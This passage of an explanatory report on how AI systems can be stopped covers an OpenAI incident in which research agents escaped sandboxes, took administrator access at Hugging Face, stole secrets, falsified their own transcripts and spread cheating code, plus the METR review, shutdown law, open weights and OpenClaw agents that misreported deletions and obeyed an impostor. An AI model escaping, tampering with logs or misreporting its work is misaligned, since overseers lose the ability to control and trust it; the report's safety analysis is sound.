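| Shut down the model family and lock its weights | Alert | By 23 July | About 4 days |
| Find and shut down a further copy | Alert | 29 July | About 10 days |

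Noticing the problem took about 47 times as long as beginning to stop it. In June, by contrast, OpenAI paused a number of tests only after the store had crashed, about eight days after the alert of 27 June. For most of that time, it had enough information but had not decided to pause them.

These agents could still do a lot in five and a half hours. In that time, agents took control of one of the machines that ran the software store, created a new administrator account, and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. At Hugging Face, agents had gone from their first command on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

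Ending a run stopped the agent because every agent depended on computing that OpenAI supplied. This would not be true of agents that pay for their own computing. But stopped agents had left keys and code in the store, and on 19 July, agents running on a different research model used them to regain administrator access. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The number of leftover units does not account for keys, code, accounts or storage areas that agents leave behind.

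The copy found on 29 July was an ordinary leftover unit. It was a *checkpoint*, or saved version, of a model from the same family as the research model, and it was still receiving a little traffic. OpenAI had reported the whole family shut down six days earlier and had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. OpenAI owned every copy and could switch any of them off, but it first had to know where they were.

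### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident while its own investigation was still under way. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at its offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI set the limits of their investigation, which excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own handling of the incident and everything after 13 July. It could also remove confidential details from the published account.

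Nobody could have read the transcripts in the time available, since many ran to millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them all.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. It went through all the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans, and rated the passages it found. Other AI agents summarised the results in more than a thousand pages. The researchers read selected passages and checked what they could.

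This reader was fast but unreliable. It left a large amount of data out of one draft graph and once reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had deceptively given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but could not rule this out.

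How OpenAI chose the transcripts mattered as much as who read them. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR traced a sample of messages back to their senders and found that most of the senders were missing from this set. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. For the third visit, it searched instead for every agent that had used the main board, which added about a thousand transcripts. METR discovered only then that some agents had succeeded in altering their own records.

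### What the central records caught and missed

Because OpenAI kept the records in one place, the researchers could match messages to the agents that wrote them and follow a project from the first suggestion to the last assignment. Investigators of a peer-to-peer botnet have no such central record. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and six more to a likely sender. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but contained a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself, because some transcripts broke off early and others had gaps where a sandbox had reset.

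All 100 messages in this check came from the main board, but agents also left messages elsewhere in the store and on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages that passed through the store. METR's searches suggest that the outside services carried only a small share.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, agents falsified the record so that a command appeared to produce one result when the machine had done something else. When the agents reasoned about this, they considered the imagined scorer, not human investigators, but the altered records could have misled either. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test. METR thinks large-scale forgery is unlikely because it would have expected to find some moderately serious cases as well, but a well-made forgery might leave no visible trace.

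OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Both could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts METR received, but METR guesses that a scorer would have used transcripts like those.

The agents could falsify these entries because they had broken into the part of the system that ran their commands and returned the results. As in the SEDA attestation scheme, a record can be trusted only if it is protected from the software it describes, so at least one log must stay out of the agent's reach even after the agent escapes its sandbox.

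The larger gap was that nobody read the records in time. OpenAI would have scored close to 100 per cent throughout the attack on the share of agents it could see. It already used *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which software reads the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, but mainly for its staff's coding agents and much less for research tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but an attack is easier to detect after a company has studied it.

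### Cheating that spreads

The incident alone cannot show how much the agents influenced one another. Agents with impossible tasks might have cheated anyway, and those that found the board were probably the ones already looking for a way round the rules. However, the timing of events gives some clues.

Early on 11 July, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. The share rose rapidly after one agent confirmed a way to read the company's files. METR had an AI sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, but did not check the sorting in detail. The AI found that 97 gave getting information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, while 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Most of them therefore seem to have had their own reason to join, and another agent's success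 gave them a way to act on it.

The falsified records are better evidence that the board mattered. At least three agents seem to have found ways to alter the record of their own actions, but their methods did not spread widely. One probably crashed its own run, and the other two do not seem to have published code that others could easily use. On the afternoon of 9 July, another agent posted ready-made code, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had altered their records. METR is not sure why the earlier methods failed to spread, and its reconstructed times may be wrong.

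If agents can pass on ways to cheat, tests of a single agent are misleading. Suppose an agent working alone cheats once in 100 runs. A tester who runs it 20 times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no cheating. But if 256 copies work at once, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will cheat without having seen another do so, and the others may copy it if they can see it. Even an accurate measure of how often the agent cheats alone would therefore be a poor predictor of the group's behaviour.

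Testing a small group is better but still limited, because Apt and Kozen proved that no general procedure can determine how a system behaves at every size. A useful test would place one cheating agent in groups of different sizes and measure how far the cheating spreads.

The same reasoning applies to one of OpenAI's more encouraging findings. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate in the research setting. But among tens of thousands of agents, a few are still likely to misbehave, and the result then depends on whether the other agents can see them.

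### A pause unless the alarm is false

Under its new rules, OpenAI aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

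The 30-minute rule changes what happens when people are unsure whether to stop a run. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, the responders would have needed proof of a false alarm to let it continue, which they lacked because the alarm was real. Staff could still make the same mistake if they assume that activity is harmless because they can explain it. The rule also helps only after a monitor has raised an alert.

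A newer system called Control Room shortens the last step. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from OpenAI's most capable research models also stops. This works like a lease and has the same drawback, since a fault in Control Room would halt harmless research.

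Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that all this monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. Pauses also delay work. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The monitors worked that time, but OpenAI had again failed to isolate its models.

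OpenAI is also giving outsiders a more regular role. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, names METR and three other organisations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This access depends on OpenAI's consent, and the company can also change its own pause rules. According to EconoTimes, California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from their testing environments. The state is seeking a court order that would require safeguards.

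## Hosted AI models and models anyone can download

OpenAI could end its agents' runs in July because it held the models' weights and supplied the computers. A developer has the same control over a *hosted* model, which stays on computers the developer runs or rents while customers send requests and get answers. The developer can instead publish the weights in an *open-weight* release. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy, change it or pass it on.

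Some developers host a model and also release its weights. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. Anyone can now download them from Hugging Face.

### Who can log, change and withdraw a model

Published weights do not always end up on the user's own machine, because other companies can host them too.

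| Power | Developer hosts the model | Another company hosts the published weights | User runs a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log use | Developer | Hosting company | User, if anyone |
| Change the model's behaviour | Developer, for everyone at once | Hosting company, for its own customers | User, for that copy |
| Cut off a user | Developer | Hosting company, though the user can go to another | Nobody, short of taking the computer |
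| Withdraw the model | Developer | Hosting company, from its own service | User, by deleting the copy |

The middle column matters most for very large models. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a home computer with 64 gigabytes. Most people who want to use these weights will therefore need a hosting company, which can keep logs and block customers much as Moonshot can. But an overseer would have to approach each hosting company separately, and an organisation with its own servers doesn't need a hosting company.

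### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of good answers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how it uncritically praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

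The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Waymo's school-bus fault also came from a combination of features that seemed harmless separately.

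The update then went through four kinds of checks:

- Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do with the model.
- Expert testers talked with the model, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. None of them flagged sycophancy explicitly.
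- In an *A/B test*, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well on a test that counts approval, even if its advice is bad. OpenAI launched the update because of the good test results, despite its testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

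OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, while users complained publicly. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the written instructions the model receives before a user's first message, to reduce the harm quickly, much as Waymo keeps its cars off certain roads while engineers work on a fault. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was complete about four days after the update had been completed.

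The rollback changed the model for everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT, without requiring them to install anything. It could not undo the advice people had already received. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Even a four-day fault can matter at this scale. If one in 100,000 of those users (an invented proportion) had acted on bad advice that weekend, that would have been 5,000 people.

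OpenAI had sent out the faulty update through the same channel as the correction, and just as fast. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected users to notice little difference, and it admits that it said too little about the changes in its release notes. People who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice therefore had no warning that they were talking to a different model.

If OpenAI had published the weights of both versions, the flattering one would have reached only people who chose to install it, and some of them might still be using it.

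### What a developer can do after publication

A developer that finds a fault in published weights can release a corrected version and urge people to switch, but it cannot update the copies they already have. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that people had downloaded Meta's open model more than a million times. If a million separate copies existed and 95 per cent of their owners switched to a corrected version, 50,000 uncorrected copies would remain, and their owners could make more.

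Kimi K3 is a recent example. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August 2026 to look for a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot has since trained a successor, K3.1 Pro, but this does not change the copies of K3 that people have downloaded.

A developer can reduce this problem by hosting a model before publishing its weights. For up to 12 days, Moonshot could still have corrected K3.1 Pro for every user. That would have been long enough to notice a fault like GPT-4o's, which OpenAI noticed in two days. Hosting a model first is less useful against harms that appear only after someone retrains a copy, because customers of a hosted service cannot freely alter the model's weights.

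### Moonshot's cuts to hacking skills

A developer that wants to limit what people can do with an open-weight model has to act before publishing it. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the data and practice environments it used to train K3.1 Pro, while trying to keep the model's general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights.

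Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model must find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. The table combines the scores that AsiaOne and Constantin report.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Similar version of K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

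The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, so publishing it still gave people a model much better at hacking than K3.

One likely reason is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that understands a program well enough to repair a flaw can often work out how to exploit it. Another likely reason is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much further training, so filtering the later material would not remove what K3 had already learned.

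Moonshot's aim also depends on what other developers do. If a rival releases a more capable model, Moonshot can publish stronger weights without exceeding what is already available. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model already scored higher on this test. Because an attacker could use that model instead, Moonshot's release added less to the danger than the score of 81 per cent suggests, and the cuts also achieved less.

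### How well removal survives further training

The scores apply to K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it. Someone with the weights can train the model further on a smaller set of new material, a process called *fine-tuning*, and may be able to restore what the developer removed. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that how hard this is depends heavily on when the developer removed it.

*Unlearning* is the easiest method to reverse. It adjusts a finished model so that it stops producing certain knowledge. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on only 400 examples from a general-purpose dataset, about 40 per cent of attempts to get harmful output succeeded. Unlearning had suppressed the harmful capabilities without fully erasing them.

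Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data lasts longer than unlearning, which removes the knowledge after training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training meant to restore knowledge related to biological threats. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), undoing filtering in models with 1.8 billion parameters took between 1.5 and 13 times as much text as undoing unlearning, depending on how finely the researchers had filtered the data. This advantage grew with model size.

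In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered the training data and also trained the model, at intervals, to get worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

These results are encouraging for developers who plan ahead, but they provide little evidence about K3.1 Pro, which is about 1,500 times the size of the largest model in the comparison of filtering and unlearning. In that comparison, larger models also needed less retraining relative to the computing power spent on their original training. And filtering worked in these studies because it was done before the model learned the material, whereas Moonshot started from K3, which was already trained.

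Filtering training data cannot guarantee slow relearning either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives mathematical examples in which a model holds no information about the excluded data and still recovers the ability in a single training step. This can happen because relearning depends on the model's starting point as well as on what it knows. Similarly, a Spanish speaker who has never read Portuguese will still learn it quickly. A developer can therefore make an attack require more training, but it cannot calculate how much training the attack will need just by checking which data it left out.

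### What "full shutdown" meant in SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature tried to require developers to be able to stop their most powerful models. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, eventually covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), also called this capability a "kill switch".

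The original wording was unclear about whose copies the developer had to stop. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer controlled by "a person". If that meant any person, a developer that published its weights would have had to stop copies on strangers' computers, which is impossible. The duty applied before training began, so on that reading a developer planning an open release could never have met it.

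Supporters of open models therefore feared that only closed models could comply with the bill, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, objected that the bill did not address how a shutdown would work for open models, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Wiener replied that the shutdown clause applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised to make this explicit, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, had also read the original wording that way.

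The legislature narrowed the definition in three stages:

1. On 5 June 2024, amendments to California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) replaced "a person" with the model's developer or the operator of a computing cluster. They also excluded models that people had obtained under a licence open to everyone.
2. Later that month, a committee proposed simpler wording that limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer". Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would "not contain an immutable kill switch". But the proposed text still listed "a covered model" without saying who had to control it.
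3. The version that the California Legislature passed in August closed this gap by adding "controlled by a developer" there too. It counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer had to be able to stop all its own copies, but nobody else's.

The critics had good reason to object to the first version of the clause. By August the clause no longer prevented open release, but another part of the bill could still prevent it. A developer could not make a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. When testing a model's safety, the developer also had to consider how other people might modify it. A company publishing weights had to judge the risk correctly beforehand, because it could not respond to a newly discovered danger by restricting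 access, as a company hosting a model could.

A letter published by Mozilla (2024) argued that this kind of responsibility was unreasonable. It said that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it, and that developers could not police the users of open models without harming privacy. The privacy objection is serious, but the comparison is weaker, because a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities and the bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

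The bill also required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider whether the shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure that relied on the model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California needed safety protocols but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities.

### What later laws require

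California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and does not require developers to be able to stop a model. A committee had proposed requiring them to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes this as "a disclosure requirement only", unlike the duty in SB 1047. The enacted law does not include the disclosure requirement either.

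SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they respond to critical safety incidents. The law doesn't require a company to promise that it will shut down a dangerous model, but a company that makes this promise in its framework must keep it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

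These duties also apply to open models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing its weights. The developer must issue a transparency report by the time it deploys the model. An incident report about a downloaded model can warn the authorities, but it doesn't give them or the developer a way to stop the copies.

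New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The amended text from the New York State Senate defines deployment in almost the same words. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the act's core requirements as transparency requirements. The act does not appear to include a shutdown duty either.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a way to stop AI systems safely, but only for systems in high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. This duty does not apply yet. When it does, a company that builds a recruitment tool on a downloaded model will need to include a stop function. That function will work even though the model's developer has no control over the company's copy, but it will not affect anyone else's copy.

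None of these laws requires a developer to stop copies that other people run. No developer could do that, so requiring it would amount to a ban on publishing weights. A legislature that wants a particular model to remain stoppable has to act before its weights are published. Export controls that China proposed in draft in October 2026 come closer to doing this. AsiaOne reports that they would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities.

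### The case for publishing weights

The lack of a central switch is also one of the main attractions of open weights. An order like the one that led Anthropic to withdraw two models could not remove a model from people who already have its weights. A hospital or small business that builds its work on a downloaded model does not have to worry that the developer will suddenly change it, raise the price or go bankrupt. It also does not have to send confidential records to another company.

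Outsiders can also examine an open model without the developer's permission. The METR researchers who studied OpenAI's agents could see only what the company agreed to show them, whereas anyone can download an open model, test it, alter it and repeat experiments on exactly the same version. Bloomberg Law cites the common argument that someone is more likely to find the flaws when more people are looking.

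That argument comes from open-source software and applies only partly to AI models. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can read trillions of weights in the same way, so people inspect models mostly by running experiments. Finding a flaw also helps less when the owners of existing copies don't install a correction, and attackers may even use the published discovery to exploit those copies. Because the copies start out identical, a flaw in a popular open model can make many of them fail together, and no single company can fix them all.

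Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders by letting more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A town's water company could search its programs for weaknesses without paying for a leading hosted model or showing the code to outsiders. However, attackers can run the same search and need only one weakness, while the water company has to find and repair them all.

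The balance of these effects depends on what other models can already do. If attackers already have an equally capable model, withholding another one hinders them little and deprives defenders of a useful tool. Releasing a model is riskiest when it is far more capable than every other open model, because nobody can recall it if it turns out to help attackers more than defenders.

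## AI agents that people run on their own machines

An AI agent can run on its owner's computer and still depend on a model that a company hosts elsewhere. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that spread quickly in early 2026. The project describes it as a personal assistant that people run on their own devices and reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Slack.

### A policy in three places

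An OpenClaw agent has three main parts:

- The *Gateway* is a program that stays running on the owner's computer or on a rented server. It connects the chat apps, the model and tools such as a browser or command line, and it starts scheduled jobs.
- A folder of text files holds the agent's instructions, personality and memory. The Gateway adds the instructions to the model's input on every turn.
- A language model works out each reply and action. Usually a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI hosts it, but the owner can run a local model instead.

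The agent's policy combines all three, so two agents with the same model can behave differently if their files differ. The agent can also edit its files, including its instructions, so its policy can change without anyone issuing an update.

Someone who reads all of an agent's files still sees only part of its policy. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe an agent that used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Its answers broke off with an "unknown error" when a researcher asked about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. They attribute the errors to the provider's interface, which the agent's owner could neither inspect nor change.

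The power to stop the agent is split as well.

| Who | What they can stop | What this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The Gateway and its scheduled jobs | Possibly programs that the agent started separately |
| Model provider | The agent's use of its models | The Gateway and files, which work with other models |
| Cloud host, if the agent runs on a rented server | The server | Any copies of the files elsewhere |
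| Issuer of a password or key | Access to one service | Access to everything else |

By default, the Gateway also prompts the model every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, so the agent can keep acting after its owner stops sending messages.

### How many copies, and how well protected

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of OpenClaw agents. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the project had 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in February 2026, the day after its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. Fort also writes that millions of people run OpenClaw, but he gives no source for the number, and his company sells security services.

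Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. The figure doesn't measure how many agents were active or how many people owned them. One agent in their study used the site to post an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent.

Owners can extend an agent with *skills*, add-ons that contain instructions and sometimes code. A skill becomes part of the embedded policy, so a malicious one can make the agent act against its owner. Pogorelec (2026) reported in November that over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills had delivered malware to Windows and macOS.

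The security company Trail of Bits also confirmed 24 flaws in the program itself, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Over two releases, the project fixed the flaws it could act on. But a fix protects only the users who install it, and there seems to be no published figure for how many did. Waymo, by contrast, knew which software each of its cars was running.

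Even an updated copy may lack protection. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, included a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, and it stored passwords and keys unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). The project has to balance safety against convenience. OpenClaw says it removed some features to protect systems with several users, although most people run it on one machine and never face those threats.

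### When Anthropic changed its terms

In April 2026, many owners learned how much their agents depended on one model provider. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that from 4 April, subscribers could no longer use flat-rate Claude plans with outside agent programs. Thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times what they had been paying. Steinberger called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

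The dispute was mostly about money, because an agent that works around the clock uses far more computing than a person typing questions. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) notes that owners could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid for what they used. In May, Anthropic restored support for outside agents on its subscriptions, with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

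The episode shows both the reach and the limits of a provider's power. Anthropic changed the terms for thousands of agents at once without touching any of the machines they ran on. But a week earlier, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw 🦀* (2026) had explained how to move an agent to an open model, either hosted or local. The agent's instructions and memory were on the owner's machine, so the owner could keep them after the switch. An owner could make the same switch if a provider cut off an agent for causing harm, although the agent might work less well with a weaker model.

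### Agents that reported work they had not done

Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents in February 2026 and invited 20 AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an unrestricted command line and access to email and the chat service Discord. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers were looking for failures, so their cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

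A researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret and then to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash offered what it called a "nuclear" option, which was to wipe its own email setup. It did so and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and he had to reinstall the agent's email by hand.

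Ash later told another researcher that it had deleted his name from its memory. It had removed the name from its files, but the whole conversation was still in the model's current input, and Ash soon showed that it could still identify him. An overseer who checked only the files would have believed Ash's claim.

Other reports were true but left out important information. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash warned that the scripts would waste resources and be hard to stop later, but it left the existing two running.

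These cases matter for stopping an agent as well as auditing it. An owner who asks an agent to shut down its jobs needs to check the machine to see whether they have stopped, rather than rely on the agent's reply. Ash said more than a dozen times in one conversation that it was done responding, but it answered whenever someone addressed it because it had no way to ignore messages.

A chat message is also an unreliable way to stop an agent because the agent may not know who sent it. One researcher changed his Discord name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash checked his permanent user ID and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and gave the impostor administrative access.

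The setup was unusually permissive and went against OpenClaw's advice not to let strangers talk to an agent directly. The models are also old now, and newer ones may report their work more accurately. But a better model alone would not solve the identity problem, because Ash lost its earlier warnings about the impostor when the new conversation began.

### Stopping an agent that has started others

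Ash's scripts were simple programs, but an agent can also start other agents. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* describes these as background runs for research, long tasks and slow work. By default, each session can have five active sub-agents, and these can start their own, down to five levels. Under those two limits alone, one agent could have 3,905 descendants, but another setting lets only eight run at a time.

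A sub-agent that keeps working after its parent stops is an *orphan*. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that whether stopping a parent creates orphans depends on how the parent stops.

| Event | What happens to the sub-agents |
|---|---|
| The owner types the stop command in the parent's chat | OpenClaw cancels the active ones at every level |
| A program aborts one named run of the parent | OpenClaw cancels the sub-agents of that run and their descendants |
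| A program aborts the parent's chat without naming a run | They keep working |
| The parent finishes or runs out of time | They keep working |
| The Gateway restarts | Recently interrupted ones resume by themselves |

Owners often want sub-agents to outlive their parent. If an agent hands over a long search and finishes its own part, the search should continue. Automatic recovery is also useful, since a power cut would otherwise lose hours of work. But an owner who restarts the Gateway to get rid of a misbehaving sub-agent may restart the sub-agent too. OpenClaw stops recovering a sub-agent only after repeated recoveries within a short time.

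The owner's stop command reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, and it treats a partial stop as an error. Other systems could copy this feature, which gives a direct count of leftover units, at least among those the Gateway knows about.

The Gateway's list can be wrong, however. A run with no recorded end stops counting as active after two hours, or after its time limit plus a short grace period, whichever is longer. This removes runs that crashed without recording an end, but it could also remove a sub-agent that is still working.

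Agents with separate Gateways are even harder to stop, because neither is the other's parent. In the Chaos study, a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other. Flux set up a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. The two agents stopped on their own after about an hour, but if someone had shut down only Ash, Flux's job would have kept running.

### Revoking, expiring and identifying

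An overseer who cannot find an orphaned agent may still be able to make it harmless by revoking its credentials, the passwords and keys it uses. Once the issuer marks a key as invalid, the service rejects requests that use it. The agent may keep running, but it can no longer read the mailbox or spend the money that the key gave access to.

How well revoking a key works depends on how many agents share it. If a parent and all its sub-agents share one key, revoking it cuts off every orphaned agent at once, along with any that are doing useful work. Separate keys let the owner cut off one agent without affecting the others, but only if someone has recorded which agent holds which key.

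A service also has to check the key again during a task. In an audit, Trail of Bits found that OpenClaw's permission checks did not always match what the agent then did. According to ClawBeat's summary, one lesson of the audit was that revoking access must take effect immediately, even for tasks already under way.

When permissions expire, an orphaned agent loses access to the calendar or mailbox even if its owner has forgotten that it exists. Whatever renews permissions for legitimate overnight work must not also renew them for orphaned agents.

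*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper and Mindermann, 2026) combines these ideas with identifiers for agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, two of which are directly relevant to orphans.

*Traceable identity* means that each agent has a unique identifier that others can verify. Its credentials cover only certain actions, expire after a limited time and cannot be transferred to another agent. Suppose an assistant starts a sub-agent to search for flights. The sub-agent's credential would show which agent it is, whom it acts for and that it may search but not buy. If it floods an airline's website with requests, the airline can block that one agent and tell the issuer whom to contact.

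*Interruptibility* means that a person can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. Casper and Mindermann cite advice from Singapore's technology regulator to run OpenClaw's kill switch on a system separate from the agent. Protecting the controls is hard on a home computer, because an agent with an unrestricted command line can often change the same files and settings as its owner. To be out of the agent's reach, the kill switch needs to run under at least a separate account, and preferably on a separate machine.

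An operator can interrupt an agent without shutting it down. An IBM framework described in the report first slows the agent's use of tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and uses a kill switch that allows no recovery only in critical cases. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that a person can undo them together. That would help with edited files, but not with emails the agent has already sent.

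### What has been tried

Companies already use some of these methods. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that websites can verify where they come from, and Cloudflare offers websites a way to check these signatures. Google ties an agent's credentials to the computing environment in which it runs, so a thief cannot use them elsewhere. These products show that identification works for agents whose makers cooperate, but they don't help a website recognise an agent that sends unsigned requests through its owner's browser, because those requests look much like the owner's own.

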